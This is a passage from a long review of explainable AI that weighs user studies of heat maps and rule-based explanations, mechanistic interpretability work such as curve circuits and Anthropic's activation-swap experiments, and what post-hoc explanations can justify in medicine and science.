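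After 18 cases in which two of the three groups saw explanations, all participants faced 30 new cases without any. The group that had read rules was significantly better than both other groups at naming the factor that decided the advice. Even the group without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the task may have been too intuitive. No group was significantly better than the others at predicting the advice itself. Several participants said they found it hard to apply what they had read to new situations.

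With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction. It does show that people can learn which factor mattered without learning to predict the system. To predict the advice, they also needed to know the thresholds and whether each factor raised or lowered the dose.

### How accurate does a heat map have to be?

Neither experiment varied how accurate the explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied accuracy in a study of 200 participants, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They generated wavy lines from random steps and added a bump or dip to a short stretch of each. A simulated AI put lines with an added bump in class A and lines with an added dip in class B. The random parts contained bumps and dips of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to see which stretch had decided the class.

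The heat map covered exactly the right stretch for one group. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines, with feedback after each, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the pattern |
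|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People who guessed at random on each of the 20 lines would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 11 percentage points. The group with 55% overlap had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so most of its members were probably guessing.

These results bear on Páez's claim that a simplification can give understanding if it is "true enough". In this task, shifting the heat map by 30% of its length removed most of its benefit. With a 15% shift, the drop of 6.6 points was not statistically significant, but the data were also compatible with a drop of more than 10 points, so it is unclear whether that shift did any harm. The study had no group without heat maps, but such a group would probably have stayed close to 50%, since the lines alone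 revealed so little.

Many people predicted poorly even with a fully accurate heat map. In the group with 100% overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. The heat map showed which part of the line the AI used, but people still had to discover that a bump meant one class and a dip the other. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the heat map without working out the rule, or may have been unable to put what they had learned into words.

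By Nyrup and Robinson's standard, the same accurate heat map therefore explained the AI's decisions to some people but not others, at least for the purpose of predicting those decisions. Accuracy still mattered, because almost no one scored high when the map was 30% off. Baer and colleagues tested only one simple rule and one kind of error. They also built the heat maps themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often real attribution methods produce maps accurate enough to help.

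Research with real methods has found a weaker connection between faithfulness and understanding. Baer and colleagues describe work by Julien Colin and others, who gave people saliency maps from several methods and asked them to predict an image classifier's outputs. Methods with better faithfulness scores did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some data sets they led to worse ones. But the maps differed in how complicated they looked, and the researchers did not know exactly how accurate each one was.

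### The feeling of understanding

In the insulin experiment, people who had read rules rated their understanding higher than people who had read nothing. Across all participants, however, the correlation between these ratings and correct predictions was practically zero (−0.007). In a second experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation made people follow the system's advice more often, even when it was wrong, but didn't help them make significantly better decisions.

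Baer and colleagues found a similar result. In the group with accurate heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group with 70% overlap and 37% of the group with 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could name the pattern. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with correct predictions when the heat maps were accurate, but mostly had almost no correlation with them when the heat maps were inaccurate. Users can't rely on their sense of understanding to tell whether an explanation is faulty.

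*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports an experiment with a system that judges whether sentences are positive or negative. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates of how positive each word was, participants became worse at predicting its verdicts but still rated it as equally predictable. The researchers suggest this is a case of the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. People already have opinions about whether a sentence sounds positive, and may mistake those opinions for knowledge of the system.

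The way an explanation looks can also affect how predictable a system seems. In the same research, heat maps made the system seem more predictable than bar charts with the same information did, and the researchers could not tell whether this was helpful or misleading.

### Where explanations have helped

Some results are more favourable. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which found that explanations improve users' performance overall. It also cites experiments in which saliency maps made experts better at finding manufacturing defects and reading medical images. Their expertise may have helped them judge whether a highlighted region made sense. But a map can also help a doctor find a tumour by showing her where it is, whether or not she understands the model any better.

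Some of the clearest successes come from using explanations to find a model's faults. The LIME paper describes a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations of its predictions, people trusted it less, which was the right response. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out, though, that this was a simple classifier with one obvious flaw. They also criticise two text experiments in the LIME paper for lacking a comparison group without explanations. In one, people picked the better of two classifiers, and in the other, they improved a classifier by removing unhelpful words.

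*Transferable XAI* (2026) tested explanations that show people how the factors in one prediction task relate to those in another. Participants who saw them understood these relations better, and remembered the factors better than people who saw no explanation or an explanation of only one task. The study measured this improvement rather than relying on ratings.

Counterfactual explanations also have a fairly good record, though the evidence is thin. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found that only 36 of 117 papers on the subject included user studies. Most of those studies found counterfactuals useful, usually compared with no explanation. Of 100 papers that proposed a method, only seven compared it with another method in tests on people. Developers therefore had little evidence for many of their design choices. For example, many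 assumed that the best counterfactual changes as few features as possible, but in one series of experiments people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features higher than those that changed one.

Overall, the evidence remains mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several experiments in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance, and cites a survey that found inconsistent results for understanding, trust and usability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws a bleaker conclusion, partly from a review of 34 systems by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Most of these systems gave shallow explanations, and few let users explore the model interactively, the approach Hoffman and colleagues rated most helpful. But they classified the systems by the kind of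 explanation offered, which is weaker evidence about understanding than testing what users had learned.

### Do surrogates work better than local attributions?

Páez predicts that people will understand a model better from a global surrogate, such as a small decision tree, than from local attributions or counterfactuals. A tree shows how the features combine, and a user can follow its other branches to see what would have happened in other cases. This prediction fits the trouble participants had generalizing from single explanations to new cases. Alqaraawi and colleagues similarly recommend adding information about the whole model, such as how sensitive the network generally is to noses when detecting cats, but they did not test whether this would help.

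The experiments that Páez cites support him less than he suggests. He uses the one on saliency maps to show that local methods give little understanding, but no group in it was given a surrogate model, so a decision tree might have helped just as little. He describes the insulin experiment as a test of global methods, in which rules without counterfactuals helped people and counterfactuals alone did not. But both kinds of explanation were local, since they dealt with single decisions, and the rules included a counterfactual, since they told people at what temperature the advice would have been different.

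Páez also cites a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues as evidence that decision rules work better than counterfactuals. According to van der Waa and colleagues, people in that experiment learned more from rules explaining why the system behaved as it did than from rules explaining why it did not behave differently. That is some evidence against one kind of contrastive explanation, but it doesn't show that an overview of a whole model works better than an explanation of one decision. Keane and colleagues report that all the kinds of explanation in the experiment, including answers to "what if" questions, improved performance compared with no explanation. Páez is right that few researchers test counterfactuals on users, but most of the tests that Keane and colleagues found were favourable.

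An experiment by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, cited by Páez, tested how easily people read simple models. The 51 business students who took part solved credit-scoring problems faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. Páez considers this result of limited use because the models were extremely simple and the participants were all alike. The students also only had to read the model in front of them, not use it to draw conclusions about a different model, as people must with a surrogate.

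A larger experiment comes closer to testing the value of an overview. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 1,250 people a linear model with either two or eight features. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that participants predicted its outputs better when it had fewer features and they could see the weights. But *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) cites the same research as evidence that more transparency doesn't necessarily help people detect errors. This is a problem for Páez, who wants surrogates partly so that people can find out why a model went wrong. Even seeing the actual model did not reliably help these participants notice its mistakes.

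None of these experiments compares how well separate groups predict the same opaque model's outputs after seeing either a surrogate tree or local attributions. A fair comparison would also need a group with counterfactuals, a group with no explanation, and cases where the tree and the model disagree, since the tree could mislead people in those cases. A meta-analysis cited in *Perceived System Predictability* comes closest to a general answer. It found no significant difference between types of explanation, but it measured how well people performed tasks with a system's help, not how well they understood the system.

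Páez is very likely right about a model as small as the loan example, because a tree with two questions gives the whole rule and the Shapley values do not. It is much harder to guess the result for a tree like the one Bastani and colleagues extracted from a diabetes model, which has 31 nodes and only approximates the model. A doctor with two minutes to spare might learn more from one counterfactual about her patient than from such a tree. Páez noted in 2019 that none of the methods in a well-known survey had come with a real experiment on how long people need to understand a surrogate.

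## Do methods that look inside the network meet the objection?

In 2019 Páez faulted methods that only query a model for not even trying to open the black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do open it, and try to find the internal parts and steps by which a trained network computes its outputs. Their methods are also post-hoc, since they start from a finished model. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put these methods in a separate category and reserve "post-hoc" for accounts that match what a model does but may not match how it does it.

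According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), this research aims to give explanations to theorists rather than to the public, and must test and refine hypotheses as a science does. An applicant refused a loan would probably never read the results. But if researchers can truthfully say how a network reached an output, Páez was wrong to think nobody can.

### Studying a network like an organism

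Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks in the way biologists study organisms. Engineers choose a network's layout, but during training its parts take on roles that nobody planned. Kästner and Crook think most research on explainability follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, choosing one method for each audience and question, and that the results together don't explain how the whole model works.

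One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain the mistake, and anyone who knows about them can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

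Biologists break a capacity down into simpler ones, find the part responsible for each, and sometimes rebuild the system to check that they were right. Kästner and Crook's main case, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, followed the same steps. The researchers found neurons in an early layer that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back to the input. These connections form a circuit spanning five layers and about 50,000 parameters, in which edge filters combine into short lines, and the lines into curves. To rule out that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill.

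Finally, one of the researchers built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, without training. The copy responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, because a mistaken account of the circuit would probably have produced a copy that behaved differently. The match between copy and original is better evidence than a decision tree's agreement with a model, because the researchers also got the steps in their account from the network's weights.

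But the curve circuit is only a small part of InceptionV1, and Kästner and Crook want an account of the whole system. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network, that software can do some of the work, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. They admit that the research is slow and may be worth doing only where the stakes are high. They say it is an empirical question whether a given network breaks down into intelligible parts.

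### From soccer to rugby

More recently, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, looked for internal patterns that correspond to words the model is ready to use, even if it never outputs them (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the collection of these patterns the J-space.

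A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. At the end, it gives every possible next word a score. To find the pattern for a word, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how much small changes in the activations at one layer would raise or lower that word's score later on. In simplified form, the pattern for a word $w$ is

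$$v_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left.\frac{\partial s_w}{\partial h}\right|_{n}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $s_w$ is the later score of the word, and the average runs over $N$ positions in a large sample of text. To read the model's state, a researcher compares the current activations with the pattern for each word and lists the words that match best.

Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps also consist of slopes, but with respect to pixels rather than internal activations. A slope isn't an explanation just because it is measured inside the network, so the researchers also had to test what the patterns do.

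*别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭* (Max, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes several of these tests. In one, the researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before Claude answered, the best match on the lens was "Soccer", and Claude then named it. In another, Claude had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared on the lens, followed a few layers later by "seven", though the output contained only the sentence.

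These readings might only record a decision that the model makes elsewhere. To find out, the researchers removed the Soccer pattern, inserted a Rugby pattern of the same strength, and left everything else alone. If $c$ is that strength and each $\hat{v}$ is a pattern scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$h' = h - c\,\hat{v}_{\text{soccer}} + c\,\hat{v}_{\text{rugby}}$$

Claude then answered that it had been thinking of rugby. If the pattern had only recorded the decision, it would not have had this effect, so it was one of the causes of the answer.

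The result is a little less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects patterns that tend to raise a word's score. It was still not guaranteed, since a slope averaged over many texts may not predict the effect of a large change in one of them. A stricter test is to alter an intermediate step. For example, if a researcher replaced "nine" with "eight" during the sum and the model arrived at "six", it would be much harder to argue that the pattern only makes the model more likely to say a particular word.

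### Matching the steps as well as the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the explanations that this field seeks by four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or other models.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
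- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

The soccer experiment clearly meets the first and last conditions, because it is about activations inside the network and the swap could have failed. But it doesn't show why the model selected soccer or how the later layers turned the pattern into an answer. The curve circuit comes closer to meeting the third condition because the account starts from the pixels, though it ends long before the network's output.

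Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The single neuron that can implement the bank's "and" rule, by comparing an applicant's total with 1.5, illustrates the difference. A decision tree that asks first about income and then about past defaults reaches the same decisions by a different route:

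| Applicant | Neuron's total | Tree's first answer ("Is income high?") | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 2 | yes | approve |
| High income, past default | 1 | yes | refuse |
| Low income, clean record | 1 | no | refuse |
| Low income, past default | 0 | no | refuse |

The tree's first step separates the two applicants in the middle rows, but the neuron has the same total for both, so the tree is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful. An engineer could confirm the correct account by setting the total to 2 for an applicant with neither advantage and checking that the model approves her. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore a standard for accounts of a model's algorithm, and Páez has conceded that surrogates don't describe that algorithm.

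Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a correct account of a model's behaviour in terms of the *ur-explanation*, an ideal explanation based on the structures the model has learned. Researchers can't compare their own account directly with this ideal, so they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't approximately true. Similarly, they argue, if an account correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were wrong.

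This is a good argument for the few accounts that pass such demanding tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an account of a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock face. They acknowledge that other accounts fit less well layer by layer, and that a model's performance drops when researchers substitute these accounts for part of its computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions also admit some very poor explanations, such as a complete record of every multiplication the network performs on one input. They note that this record even proves the output, but they don't consider it a good explanation. A useful explanation has to leave out some detail, which brings back the problem of surrogates that are only partly true.

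### How much of the computation the account covers

Many researchers make a network easier to read by training another network to stand in for parts of it. In one common design, a *cross-layer transcoder*, each unit reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the outputs of parts of that layer and later ones. Only a few of these units, called features, are active for any given word, so a researcher can try to work out what each one responds to. Substituting the transcoder for the parts it reproduces gives a *replacement model*. Its features and their effects on one another form an *attribution graph*, which is meant to show how the original network reached a particular output.

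The replacement model is a surrogate, so its accuracy matters. It reproduces the original exactly on any single prompt, but only because the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder fails to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that without these corrections, the replacement model's top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, so the graph doesn't explain those either.

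Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than corrections (error nodes). The *completeness* score is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features, averaged over all nodes. The stricter *replacement* score is the share of the influence running from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. For its best method, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score is lower because small losses compound along a path. If 90% of the influence came from features at every step, only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ would have avoided error nodes after five steps.

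Some results are better. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small open models. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time, though only on prompts chosen to study how models handle memory. One half is therefore not a fixed limit, but a replacement model needs to be tested on the kind of prompt in question before it is assumed to be accurate.

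The part of a graph that people read may cover much less of the network's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes research in which the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own. Larger circuits recovered more but were harder to interpret, so Rudin's dilemma about surrogates applies here too.

An incomplete account can still contain true statements. The swap from soccer to rugby didn't need a replacement model, because the researchers changed the activations of Claude itself. Interventions can also test a graph. If the graph implies that a certain feature produced the answer, a researcher can suppress that feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes. The test has to be strict, though. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts an intervention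 as successful if any of three text checks finds the intended answer in the output, and one of those checks accepts a single word of the answer.

### Who names the features?

Readers can learn very little from a graph of numbered features, so somebody has to name the features. In the loan model, an engineer might label the neuron's total "number of conditions met" or "creditworthiness". Both labels fit the totals of 0, 1 and 2, but "creditworthiness" suggests something the model has no information about, such as whether the applicant will repay. Interventions on the total would have the same effect under either label, so they can't show which is right.

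The J-lens seems to avoid this problem because its labels are words from the model's own vocabulary, but these labels can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the sample text contribute very noisy slopes, which distort the average. Their improved lens discards much of this noise and filters out spurious words, so it would sometimes have been wrong to treat every word on the original lens as part of the model's reasoning.

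Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary sentences. These sentences meet the requirement that an explanation be propositional, but so did the reasons that language models wrote for answers they had reached in other ways. Researchers still have to check the sentences against the network.

Researchers contribute more than labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that every method of finding features rests on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers who use one assume, for example, that the model's concepts combine by addition and that few are active at once. Barez and colleagues list known faults of sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start.

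Reading the weights directly can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes large weights between components that are never active together. Someone who saw only the weights could easily attribute a role to a connection that the model never uses.

### Two accounts of the same numbers

More than one account may fit a network equally well. Suppose that a layer of the loan model stores the applicant's two inputs, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for her record. One researcher describes the layer in those terms. Another describes it by the total $t = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$. Each can recover the other's numbers exactly, because

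$$x_1 = \frac{t+d}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{t-d}{2}$$

Both accounts therefore match every activation. Interventions help somewhat. Changing $d$ while keeping $t$ fixed never affects the decision, so the difference plays no part in it. But changing $t$ can affect the decision, and so can changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, so the results are consistent with both "the model uses income and record" and "the model uses the number of conditions met".

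In this case, the two descriptions are compatible, and a researcher can choose the more convenient one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a network has exactly one ur-explanation. Their argument from success gives a reason to think that a successful account is approximately true, but it doesn't establish that there is only one such account.

### Does a computation count as a mechanism?

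The result of the soccer experiment can easily be stated as a proposition: "Claude answered 'soccer' because the Soccer pattern was active, and with the Rugby pattern in its place it would have answered 'rugby'." The researchers checked the second half by swapping the patterns in Claude itself. The statement is therefore well supported for that answer, though not for every question about sports.

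Whether it has the right structure depends on which account of explanation is used. Páez would deny that it describes a mechanism, since he thinks a mechanism's parts must be located in space and time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this objection harder to answer because they define ontic explanations as consisting of real, physical entities but describe neural networks as mathematical objects. A pattern spread over thousands of activations isn't obviously a physical thing. They defend the reality of such patterns with the same argument from success, which is unlikely to persuade someone who requires a location.

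Woodward's account avoids the dispute, since the researchers directly tested how changing the pattern would change the answer. By this standard, the experiment gives a genuine explanation of why Claude named soccer. The explanation is shallow, because it shows only that Claude had chosen soccer before answering, not why it made that choice. But it still shows that Páez's claim that nobody can truthfully explain an opaque model's output is too strong, even though nobody has a full account of how Claude works.

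### What researchers in the field now claim

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer make a full account of how networks work their main priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety soon and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. He supports the shift partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A partial account of the network may be enough to show this.

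Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to its design, and reports that ordinary improvements to it make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without training a second network to untangle them. That would remove the objection that their accounts describe only a replacement.

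The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mainly on relatively few neurons to process any given word. But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a sparse autoencoder of the time into a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, even though the published scores looked good.

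## What do these outputs justify when they are offered as grounds for trust?

An account that covers only part of a network's computation could still help someone decide whether to rely on the network. Ribeiro and colleagues made this the main argument for LIME in 2016. They reasoned that people will not use a model they do not trust, and that acting on a medical diagnosis in blind faith could be catastrophic. People who see why a model made a prediction, they argued, can use their own knowledge to accept or reject it. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. LIME explains single predictions to support the first kind of trust. To support the second, an additional algorithm picks a small, varied set of predictions for the user to inspect along with their explanations.

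Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which an image network classified a picture of an acoustic guitar, assigning its highest probability, 0.32, to "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that this explanation increases trust in the network even though the prediction was wrong, because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably. But acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the explanation makes the mistake understandable while giving a reason to expect it again.

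Trusting a model is therefore different from being justified in trusting it. Trust is an attitude, or a decision to rely on something, and anything persuasive can produce it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanations with no useful content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Páez observed that a user with a clear explanation may still decide not to rely on a model. An explanation can also persuade a user to rely on a model without giving her any evidence that she should.

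### Four claims about an X-ray

Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and a saliency map highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung. A hospital could offer the map in support of any of four claims, each of which needs evidence that the map does not contain:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The cloudy patch affected this output. | The model's output after somebody alters the patch, compared with the effect of altering other patches of the same size |
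| The model generally relies on cloudy patches. | The same test on images from a representative sample of patients |
| The model relies on the right reasons. | Knowledge of what pneumonia looks like and of how the hospital collected its images |
| The model will be right about new patients. | Its results on similar patients, at the hospitals that will use it |

Even a claim about a single output needs testing, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at how an output responds to small changes in the input. A model may also use a patch in one image and ignore similar patches in others. A model that relies on medically sound features can still be wrong about new patients, for example if a new scanner makes every lung look cloudier. Predictions based on features no doctor would accept can also be accurate for new patients, as long as those features still track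 the diagnosis.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe how DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then swapped these markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. Swapping the markers changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the markers did affect the outputs.

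The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer predicted the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps had accurately shown that the networks relied on the markers, but they displayed the markers in the same way as the lungs. The researchers had to know what radiologists examine and where the images came from to recognise that the markers were a bad reason for a diagnosis and the lungs a good one.

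### From the model to the disease

The claim that a model relies on the right reasons is a claim about the world as well as the model. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She thinks link uncertainty, more than opacity, limits what people can learn from a network.

She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so the network can help them understand why some moles need attention, at least on the mostly white skin it was trained on. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network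 was tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases.

The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its designers took its success as support for a theory about exposure to hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures, which are unrelated to those hormones.

Sullivan allows that a network with high link uncertainty can show how something might come about, which she calls a how-possibly explanation. Scientists need outside evidence to establish how it actually comes about. For Deep Patient, that evidence might come from clinical trials or from studies that follow patients for years.

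In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) doubt that a strong link is enough. Their example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. It was trained on about 170,000 known structures, so a lot of good evidence connects it to real proteins, but biologists cannot learn from its predictions how proteins fold. Boge and Mosig think scientists need post-hoc methods to find out what information such a network has learned.

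They add that scientists can find this out without knowing how the network works inside. Particle physicists, for instance, found that a network hardly improved when they gave it extra physical quantities as inputs, and that performance collapsed when they removed the information about such quantities from the training data. These results were evidence that the network had been working out the quantities itself, though they did not show how.

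### Putting an output to the test

Boge and Mosig's main demand is that scientists treat any explanation they base on a post-hoc output as a hypothesis, and test it on evidence beyond the model's original data. A good test is one for which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a result $E$. Leaving out background knowledge, it is

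$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability of the hypothesis if the result occurs, and $P(H \mid \neg E)$ its probability if the result does not occur. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the result has no bearing on the hypothesis.

Their best example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict whether a compound acts on one or two targets in the body. Shapley values repeatedly highlighted a caffeine structure in the two-target compounds. One hypothesis is that this structure causes the two-target behaviour. A rival hypothesis is that it just happened to be common among the two-target compounds in this data set.

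Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and tests a new family of compounds containing caffeine. If caffeine is the cause, the chance that most of them act on two targets is 0.9, and if the rival is true it is 0.1. A positive result then raises the probability of the causal hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and a negative one lowers it to 0.1, so

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

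A second chart of Shapley values from the same data would score about 0, because both hypotheses predict that it will highlight caffeine again.

Feldmann and colleagues searched earlier publications and found a separate family of caffeine compounds that do act on two targets. Boge and Mosig's conclusion that no other reasonable explanation remained is too strong. The original data included a few compounds with the caffeine structure that acted on only one target, and the models misclassified nearly all of them, so the structure alone cannot be enough to make a compound act on two targets. Literature searches are also more likely to find successes than unpublished failures. Boge and Mosig suggest more demanding tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a compound or comparing large groups of compounds with and without it.

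Hospitals could apply the same standard to heat maps. If a heat map marks part of a tissue image as tumour, Boge and Mosig recommend cutting the marked region out of the tissue and checking it for the mutations that drive tumours. Looking at the image again would be a much weaker test, since the image contains no direct evidence of mutations.

### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

Oh defends post-hoc methods on similar grounds, arguing that scientists learn about the world by going back and forth between a model's behaviour, post-hoc outputs, their own expertise and experiments. An explanation can help them do this even if it is only approximately true, as long as they state its limits and test its implications.

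Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on other cell types and on nerve structures. The researchers followed up what the post-hoc methods highlighted by measuring the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. They found that the distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

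The measurements support this finding, and they would support it equally well if the idea had come from a lucky guess. The post-hoc outputs were useful for suggesting what to measure. Oh also concedes that the framework does not yet specify how to measure whether an explanation is within acceptable limits.

Oh and Jin's later paper is stricter about what the outputs can support by themselves. They write $f$ for the phenomenon, $h^*$ for the model and $g^*$ for the explanation, and connect them in a chain:

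$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

A reliable model's outputs match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation matches the model. Oh and Jin argue that even when both matches are perfect, scientists cannot conclude that the phenomenon has the structure the explanation describes, because neither match tests that structure.

The COVID-19 networks are the easiest case because tests at new hospitals exposed their mistake. A model's reliance on posture would be harder to detect if staff at every hospital positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones for X-rays. That model would give the same result as one that relied on the lungs for every available patient, so testing at more hospitals would not distinguish them. A researcher would have to alter images or find a ward where all patients lie in the same position.

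In their last case, the model does not rely on any misleading feature. For illustration, suppose a disease develops in exactly those people who have two particular gene variants. One model multiplies two yes-or-no inputs, and another adds them and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. Both models predict the disease correctly for everyone, and a faithful explanation of either would correctly describe its steps. But a biologist could not tell from these explanations how the body combines the two genes' effects. If she believed that the body worked as one of the models did, she would be right only by luck.

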